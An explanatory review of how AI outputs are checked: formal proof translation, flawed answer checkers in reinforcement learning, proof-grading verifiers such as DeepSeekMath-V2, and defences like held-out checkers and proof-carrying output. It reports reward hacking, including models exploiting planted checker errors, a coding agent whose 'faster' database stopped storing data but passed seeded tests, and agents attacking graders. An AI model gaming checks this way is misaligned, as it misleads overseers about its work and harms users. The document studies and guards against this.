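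But they go too far when they write that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the prose proof is correct. The formal proof at least shows that the prose proof's conclusion is true. And wherever a lemma in the paper matches one in the Lean code, the lemma is true, even if the paper's argument for it has a gap. The two documented mismatches, both in intermediate estimates, don't show how much of the paper matches the Lean code.

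Bastounis and colleagues argue that having an AI translate the Lean proof back into English and publishing that instead would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to check the translation too. A correct prose proof is worth the trouble because mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is basically an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

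### Why no algorithm can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation. They imagine a textbook author who picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

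The algebra is trivial if N exists. N doesn't exist when p is x₁ + x₂ − n, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate the passage. But Lean's `sInf` function returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses `sInf` silently sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

A translator that always gave a verdict and never made this mistake would have to determine, for every polynomial, whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this when there are nine or more unknowns x. The proof builds on the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which shows that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

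Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Deciding whether N exists is harder still. Suppose a magic box could tell whether any given program halts on any given input. Asking it about input 0, then input 1, and so on would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever, if there is one. But if the program halted on every input, the search would never end, so it would never show that N doesn't exist. By building more such conditions into the definition of N, the researchers obtain harder and harder problems without limit. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

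The result is less discouraging in practice than that phrase suggests. It applies to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or declare that no translation is possible. It does not apply to one that may also answer "I can't tell", and Bastounis and colleagues say that a translator will have to admit ignorance in many cases. Human translators have no algorithm for the problem either, but they mostly don't need one, because mathematicians usually show that a number exists before they use it, and a translator can query an author who hasn't. Lean can enforce this. Its function `Nat.find`, like the textbook passage, picks out the smallest number with a given property, but it requires a proof that there is one, so a translation of the passage that used `Nat.find` would not compile without it.

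### How often translations go wrong

For ordinary work, the error rate on ordinary text matters more than the worst case, and that rate is high. In May 2026 researchers at Meta announced that their system had formalised large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks, in about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who soon examined the results. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which, according to Meta's paper, the system had formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find an accurate formalisation among them. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mostly with other AI models.

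*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Of the translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If every faithful translation compiled, about a third of those that compiled meant something different from the original.

They also describe a test in which Cornish and colleagues gave translators deliberately wrong mathematics to see whether the errors would survive. One item was the step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. An AI translator called Kimina wrote this step in Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Every specially trained translator in the test altered statements like this, and the ones that were best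 at translating correct statements did it most. Rute says that placing contradictory assumptions before a theorem is one of the simplest ways to make a bad Lean proof look convincing, although he wrote in December 2025 that such tricks had been rare.

### The same gap in software

Before anyone can prove something about a program, somebody has to translate the program into a language that a proof tool can handle and write down what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that AI has made proofs easy enough to produce that these two steps are now the bottleneck.

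They start with a case in which Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a library for building AI agents, mostly in Lean, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Finding bugs this way is fairly safe even if the formal description is inaccurate, because a programmer can confirm each bug in the real code. But a proof that there are no bugs depends on the description being accurate.

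The formal description of a program can be badly wrong. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a published method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the actual program. If the description can be run, a simple safeguard is to give it and the program the same inputs and compare the results. This exposes some differences but doesn't prove the two equivalent.

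The other translation, from what people want to what they write down, has no such test. For a queue that several parts of a program use at once, programmers might want a proof that it never corrupts memory, that items come out in the order they went in, or that no part of the program can block the others. They must also decide whether to allow for the computer running out of memory. The proof covers only the properties they chose, under the assumptions they made. The operating-system kernel seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, has a proof that it does exactly what its specification requires for every input, but experts spent years on the specification first.

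Language models can draft specifications much faster, with mixed results. In a study of Verus, a tool for verifying programs written in Rust, the models' specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. Other language models asked to judge those specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

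## Tests and answer checkers used to train models

Few programs come with a proof, so the usual check is a test suite. For questions with a short answer, such as a number, an *answer checker* finds the final answer in the model's response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with an answer key. Developers use test suites and answer checkers to train models as well as to grade them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on such training.

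Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. A program that compares text treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right. But the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Results also depend heavily on a checker's settings. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of a set of answers that were all equivalent to the answer key. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

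Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. When researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80-fold, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In another study, an attacker who kept trying found wrong fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. Test suites can also be too strict. When language models wrote replacement tests for such tasks, 61.9% of the replacements rejected the correct fix.

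### How a checker's verdict becomes a reward

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with rewards above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

A common version of the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the checker accepts one answer out of eight, that answer scores about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each, so a rare success has a strong effect. If the checker accepts all eight, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

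This procedure treats a wrong answer that the checker accepts the same as a right one. Suppose that each round of training doubles the weight of every accepted answer relative to every rejected one. Suppose also that, before training, 1% of the model's answers use a trick that fools the checker, while 20% of its answers to an easy question and only 0.1% of its answers to a hard one are right.

| | Easy question: right | Easy question: trick | Hard question: right | Hard question: trick |
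|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| After 5 rounds | 85% | 4% | 2% | 24% |
| After 10 rounds | 95% | 5% | 8% | 84% |

On the hard question, the share of accepted answers rises from about 1% to 92%, mostly because the model learns the trick. A developer who saw only the reward would think the model had learned to solve the question. The trick is rare at the start but still ten times as common as a right answer, and training amplifies both equally.

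The model first has to produce the trick by chance, since doubling a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If each answer has a 1% chance of using the trick, it will appear in about 8% of groups of eight answers, which is often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

A checker's error is *random* if it depends on nothing about the answer except whether it is right. It is *systematic* if it depends on some other property, such as the format or a particular word. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property, but a random error has no such property to learn.

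The checker in the opening section's example accepted 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, right answers receive an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10. The gap of 0.85 is smaller than a perfect checker's gap of 1, but it still favours right answers. In general, the gap is 1 minus the false-acceptance rate minus the false-rejection rate. In theory, the model learns more slowly as the gap shrinks, learns nothing when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative.

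Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In one experiment, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of the questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% when all the verdicts were correct. Moderate random errors are therefore little reason for a developer to discard a checker.

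Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed. In a different study, reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual answers, instead of on whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and results from that family can be hard to interpret. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Other researchers attribute the gain to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the model.

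### Systematic errors can stall training or ruin it

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for up to 500 steps with each planted error, then measured how often the models got new sums right:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
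|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
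| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues trace the very different effects of the two planted words to what the models did to trigger each error. The "python" error ruined training. To trigger it, the models began to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output, rather than just inserting the word into their usual working. Training rewarded this and penalised ordinary arithmetic, which the models then unlearned.

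The checker's error of accepting answers that contained "Certainly" only stalled training, because a model can open with "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word, the checker accepted nearly all of them. The answers in a group then all had the same reward, so the model had nothing more to learn from.

In a third version, "python" triggered a false acceptance only half the time. The models never exploited this error, and they learned almost as well as with the exact checker. A plausible reason is that using the word stops being worthwhile once answers without it pass more than half the time. Even the full "python" error did not harm a model already trained to follow instructions, because that model never wrote the word during training.

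Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. The outcome depended mostly on how common the phrase was at the start of training and whether answers containing it were right more or less often than the model's other answers. The phrase "reason step by" was fairly common, and answers containing it were right less often. Rewarding it led the model to repeat its instructions over and over, and its success rate fell to 2%. Answers containing "let me verify" were also right less often, but the phrase was rarer. It disappeared during training, and the model's success rate reached 89%.

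The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training would go. Training went worse with a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on only one side than with a checker that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted only some of the same wrong answers. The one-sided error probably pushed the models towards systematically overestimating or underestimating. A checker that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly 100% of correct answers, but this only delayed training because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

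Checkers that nobody has sabotaged can have the same weakness. On one logic benchmark, a model is supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the response labels each example correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Comparing the reward with an exact score

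In most real tasks, nobody can measure how far the reward drifts from the truth during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible for it. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features settle each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven kinds of degraded checker. An exact checker also scored every answer, but its scores were not used in training.

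One degraded checker tested whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, which went from citing five or six features to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in another. If three features matter, an explanation that cites those three plus five others would get full marks from this checker. The exact checker would give it about 0.55 out of 1, because it also measures what share of the cited features matter. In the first run, the degraded checker's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905 on it.

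Other defects had different effects:

- A checker that looked only at whether the model stated the right decision gave almost every answer full marks. In 137 of 150 training steps the model had nothing to learn from, and its exact score ended at 0.714.
- A checker that misread each feature 5% of the time did little damage (0.821), but one that misread each feature 15% of the time left the model at 0.678. This is consistent with models tolerating moderate noise, because with ten features a 15% error on each one corrupts about 80% of answers.
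- A checker working from an outdated copy of the rules, with one rule missing, did no measurable harm (0.875 and 0.840). It gave many wrong scores but still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

This suggests testing a checker's rankings before training anything. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations. The checker that allowed padding preferred the worse one 21% of the time, and the one that looked only at the decision did no better than chance. They also found that, when the same amount of misranking reached the training signal, checkers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly.

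The direction of these results is better supported than their size. In ten repeat runs with other software and settings, the checker that allowed padding always lowered the exact score, and in seven of them the effect was clearly larger than the measurement error. But the score fell by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

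### When many questions share a wrong answer

In the toy calculation, the trick stayed ten times as common as the right answer on the hard question. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result that an idealised form of training preserves such ratios exactly. Ordinary training doesn't, because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so making a wrong answer more likely on one question tends to make it more likely on others. Training on questions where the checker accepts that answer makes it more likely, and training on questions where the checker rejects it makes it less likely.

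The researchers tested this with a tiny model of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For every problem, the checker accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer, so its error rate never changed. They varied only how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the answers that the checker accepted were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model got 97.4% of problems right. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, training raised the share to 16.0%, and the model got 84.0% right. This difference almost disappeared in a control version with separate parameters for each problem, as expected if it depends on the problems sharing parameters.

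The evidence for the rise to 16.0% is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the two conditions. Across ten runs, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below the starting share. With triple the learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

Two repairs to a checker that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. It seems best to start repairs with the wrong answers that a model already gives to many different questions. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about larger models, which they did not test.

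### The database that stored nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to speed up a *key-value store*, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The tests generated their values by a predictable procedure from a starting number, called a seed. The new program kept the seed and recalculated each value when a test read it, so it would have lost any real user's data.

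The agent was revising a program, not being trained, but selection works the same way in both cases. The agent could try one version after another against fixed tests, and any version that passed and ran fast had the advantage.

Krentsel and colleagues identify two separate faults. The specification omitted the requirement that the store keep whatever values users supply, and the test values were unlike real data. The researchers admit that they hadn't thought to write the storage requirement down. A human engineer would probably have taken it for granted.

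Agents have also gone after the grading system itself, as METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

A proof could have prevented the database trick if somebody had specified that the store must return the last value saved under each name, whatever that value is. Such a proof would cover every value the specification allows, not only those a test suite tries. In this case, though, tests with unpredictable values would have exposed the trick with much less work.

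Proofs are more useful when an agent will make many changes. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a data compression program written in Lean with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and Lean rechecked the proof after each change, so an agent could not gain speed by giving up this guarantee, as the database agent had done. On a 212-megabyte collection of files, lean-zip took 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a version written in Rust. Some other compression libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

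The project still needs benchmarks to show whether a change is an improvement. The proof guarantees only that the data is preserved, so it would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged and compressed nothing.

### Checkers held out from training

The training record cannot show whether a model is exploiting its checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing a situation where every answer the checker accepts is right with one where some are wrong. The checker gives identical verdicts in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, and no analysis of that record can tell the two apart. The paper also shows that the problem can reinforce itself, because wrong answers contribute more to the training signal as they make up more of the accepted answers.

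Finding such errors therefore requires information from outside the training process. One source is a *held-out checker*, a separate set of tests or answers not used in training. If the training reward rises but the held-out score does not, the model may be learning to satisfy the training checker without getting better at the task. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, overly lenient tests for a set of programming problems inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20.

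*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) similarly recommends keeping some evaluation cases away from coding agents while they work. Krentsel and colleagues recommend withholding the inputs for the final evaluation. Somebody then has to write or label cases that can't be used for training. A checker also stops being really held out if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it, because they are selecting for whatever errors the checker makes.

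Withholding test cases is also not enough if they resemble the ones used in training. The database that stored nothing would still have passed if the new test values had come from the same predictable generator. Held-out cases need to come from a different source, ideally real use.

A held-out checker can only detect a problem. Fixing it requires training on better information, which takes a lot of money or time when that information comes from experts or slow computations. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their faulty checker with the exact one on some training steps. Doing this on every tenth step rescued most of the runs that would have stalled. In the "python" case, training still collapsed when they used the exact checker on every tenth step, but not when they used it on every second step. In most cases, the models kept triggering the error but also learned to get the sum right.

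Moya and colleagues propose using *audits*, a source of information that takes less work to obtain, to establish whether some of the accepted answers are right. They use the results to steer the model away from wrong answers that were accepted and towards right ones. In a test on a language model, this reduced the errors and increased the number of right answers, even though they audited only part of the output. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward.

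### Answers that come with a certificate

The other defence is to require a proof with each answer. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) call this *proof-carrying output* in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule in a formal language that defines which outputs comply for a given input. A computer must always be able to decide whether an output complies. The AI system returns its answer with a proof that the answer complies, and an independent program checks the proof. The idea extends *proof-carrying code*, in which a program arrives with a proof that it is safe to run.

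In the tax case, the input would be a person's signed documents and their answers to multiple-choice questions, and the output would be the tax due. The proof would show that the amount follows from those documents under the published rules. It doesn't have to show that the AI system calculates everybody's tax correctly, which would be much harder. Nobody needs to understand how the system reached its answer. Avni and colleagues also built working examples for a self-driving vehicle's compliance with its rules and for the transparency of recommendations.

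Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment on a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The commitment fixes the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, without revealing the proof. If an auditor later asks for the proof, the user reveals it, and the auditor can confirm that it matches the commitment. This prevents anyone from inventing a justification afterwards or denying what the AI system produced.

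Unlike a test suite, a sound proof checker never accepts an answer that breaks the published rule, however many times an AI system tries. But the method works only where somebody can write the rule formally, which excludes free-form prose. It also doesn't check whether the inputs and the rule are correct. If a person leaves out some of their income, the certificate will be valid but the calculated tax will be wrong. A system trained to produce certified answers would presumably exploit any loophole in the rule, just as the coding agent exploited a missing requirement.

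The authorities would have to do much of the work, turning their regulations into formal rules and keeping those rules up to date. Avni and colleagues also want the authorities to publish small language models trained on example cases and their proofs, so that AI systems can produce the certificates reliably.

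## An AI trained to grade proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs in ordinary prose usually have no final answer to compare with a key, so answer checkers are little use for them. Researchers have trained models to judge written solutions instead. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was right, but they labelled each training example only by its final answer. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled 800,000 individual steps.

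Cobbe and colleagues knew that flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. A model trained on final answers would learn to mark the crossing out as correct whenever it gave the right answer.

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system that writes whole proofs and grades them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it.

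### Training the grader

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a model solution to compare it with. It writes an analysis of the faults it finds and then gives a score. As long as it follows the required format, its reward during training is

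1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

If the expert gave 0 and the verifier predicts 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

This reward does not depend on the content of the analysis. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its third line divides by a quantity that might be zero. A verifier that missed this error but gave 0 because it objected to a valid later step would get the full reward. The verifier can therefore learn to invent faults in flawed proofs, and anyone who relied on its analysis would repair the wrong line.

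Other AI graders also reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts judge 888 AI-written proofs in university-level mathematics, then tested 11 models on them. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'.

### Grading the grader

To remedy this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grading model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the faults that the verifier reports exist. Experts scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those scores. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are spurious and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the faults are real, the analysis describes them accurately, and its score for the proof follows from them.

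The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. In the example above, the verifier would now get no reward, because the only fault it reported was spurious.

On proofs held out from training, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores for the proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier that scored the analyses had also supplied part of the training reward, so new scores from experts would have been better evidence of improvement.

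The meta-verifier also doesn't catch faults that the verifier overlooks, because it is instructed to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the part of the reward that compares scores penalises those omissions.

Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier with a stricter meta-verifier. They gave the meta-verifier the experts' account of what is wrong with each proof, so it could also penalise missed faults. A verifier rewarded for both its verdicts and its reasons rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs in a held-out set of 94, compared with 67.3% for one rewarded only for its verdicts. However, an expert has to annotate every proof used in training.

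### Training the proof writer

The verifier's score for a proof then becomes the reward for the generator that wrote it. When Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The generator could fix flaws that the verifier pointed out, but it judged its own work less strictly than the verifier did.

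They therefore made self-assessment part of the training. After each proof, the generator writes an analysis and a score in the same format as the verifier's. Its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment).

The mark for the self-assessment is 1 minus the gap between the two scores, multiplied by a meta-verification score for the analysis. If the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards include:

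| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator gets a small reward for reporting the failure and none for claiming success. It gets the most reward by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes.

Strictly speaking, though, the formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, not for being honest. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof 1, a generator that also overlooks the error gets the full reward, while one that reports it and gives itself 0 gets only 0.76.

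Practice at solving problems does not reliably teach a model to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how well the models judged solutions from a different model. Training to solve barely changed the judging accuracy of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (from 45.6% to 46.0%), while training to judge raised it to 62.3%. Training to judge also made this model slightly better at solving problems than training to solve did. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, judged about equally well after either kind of training (68.8% after training to solve and 69.5% after training to judge).

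Kong and colleagues found a similarly loose connection between writing and grading proofs in much larger models. On 31 problems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78). But several models were too strict with valid proofs, and the correlation between proof writing and overall grading ability was only 0.21.

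Training a generator against a fixed verifier also invites reward hacking. Cobbe and colleagues saw a similar effect without further training the generator. When they had their verifier pick the best of many solutions to each problem, results improved up to 400 solutions and then got worse, which they attribute to the risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the verifier. DeepSeek's defence is to keep retraining the verifier on the generator's newest proofs, which are the most likely to fool it.

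### Replacing the experts' labels

Retraining requires scores for the new proofs, which take experts longer to produce as the problems get harder and the errors subtler. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by grading each proof many times. Their rule has three settings: the number of analyses per proof (n), the number of times the meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports errors (m), and the number of confirmed analyses needed to mark a proof down (k).

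Here is how it would work with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, numbers invented for illustration:

1. The verifier analyses a proof eight times. Five analyses find no fault and give 1, one gives 0.5 for a missing detail, and two give 0 because the proof assumes without justification that a function is continuous.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each of the three critical analyses five times. It confirms the first zero four times, the second zero three times and the 0.5 only once. Both zeros have a majority, so they count as valid.
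3. The rule looks at the analyses with the lowest score, which is 0. Two of them are valid and k is 2, so the proof gets the label 0.

A simple vote among the eight analyses would have passed this proof. The rule gives more weight to a confirmed objection than to several analyses that found nothing, because confirming a fault is easier than spotting it. If the meta-verifier had confirmed only one of the zeros, the researchers would have discarded the proof or sent it to an expert. If it had confirmed none of the three objections, the label would have been 1.

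In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human labels completely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figures.

Repeated grading works well for faults that the verifier detects some of the time. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of detecting a fault, at least one of eight will report it 94% of the time. But repetition can't help with a fault that the verifier never detects. All eight analyses would pass the proof, the label would be 1, and the next version of the verifier would be trained on that label to grade such proofs as correct.

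### Results

For the hardest problems, the system alternated between writing and grading proofs. It began with 64 proofs of a problem and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the faults found in grading, graded the new versions and repeated the process. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds.

Human experts graded the contest results, but the system's own verifier graded some of the other tests:

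| Test | Who graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | Solved 5 of 6 problems |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | Solved 4 of 6, with partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a contest for undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points (the best human score was 90) |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Beat Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, and was competitive with it on the advanced half |
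| 91 of DeepSeek's own problems | Its own verifier | Beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | Its own verifier | Scores rose as the system revised its proofs more times |

The expert-graded results are much stronger evidence, because a generator that had only learned to get high scores from the verifier would not have done well on them. They are also evidence about the verifier's accuracy, since the proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 gradings, and on the other problems the system typically identified real faults in its own work. However, the three contests had only 24 problems in total.

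Other systems have since done better at the olympiad. DeepSeek's five solutions were worth 35 of 42 points, the same score Google DeepMind and OpenAI earned at the 2025 contest. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote, also called Xiaohongshu, became the first AI to earn a perfect score in July 2026. A system from Huawei also earned a perfect score, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026).

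### One model as both writer and grader

DeepSeek used a single model, the final version of the generator, both to write and to grade proofs in the search, so the grader had the same training as the writer. Its evidence was still somewhat independent, because each grading started with only the problem and the finished proof, without the reasoning that had produced it.

Having a model check its own proof in a separate call may not be enough. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving research-level results that at first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, so the developers moved to a more independent checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) likewise reports that models lean towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves or from their own model family. When the verifier and solver came from different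 families, the verifier helped less the more its own solutions resembled the solver's.

*QEDBENCH* (2026), by contrast, found that AI judges had a negligible tendency to favour proofs from their own model family. Human experts graded the university-level proofs, and the analysis adjusted for each proof's quality and each judge's strictness. These contrasting findings may be compatible. The analysis estimated the average effect on scores across good and bad proofs, so it could miss a bias that appears only when a proof is wrong. A judge can also overlook the same error as the model that wrote the proof without favouring that model, if it would overlook the error in any proof.

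The best evidence about shared blind spots comes from a system that NVIDIA built on DeepSeek's design. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) reports that official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own graders had put the total at about 32, as did a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) that assessed the proofs after the contest. The system's graders and the jury both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, even though the models came from four different companies.

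NVIDIA's graders are differently trained versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The researchers compared several rules for accepting a proof on a set of 300 difficult proofs, and counted a proof as right if the jury gave it full marks:

| Graders | Full-mark gradings required | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
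| Version trained on worked examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specially trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specially trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The system used the fourth rule, although that rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. A false rejection usually only delays the search, because the proof stays in the pool and the system can still revise or submit it, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof.

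Both specialists started from the same model, but their different training made their judgments somewhat independent. Used alone, the version trained on worked examples accepted eight wrong proofs. The other specialist rejected six of those eight, while the general-purpose version would have rejected only two.

The remaining two each passed all 24 gradings by the three versions. One had only a minor flaw, but the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. If each grading had a 50% chance of missing that error, 24 independent gradings would all miss it about once in 17 million times, so the gradings were clearly not independent. The true false-acceptance rates may also be higher than the table shows, because the same jury that supplied the right answers was too generous at the olympiad.

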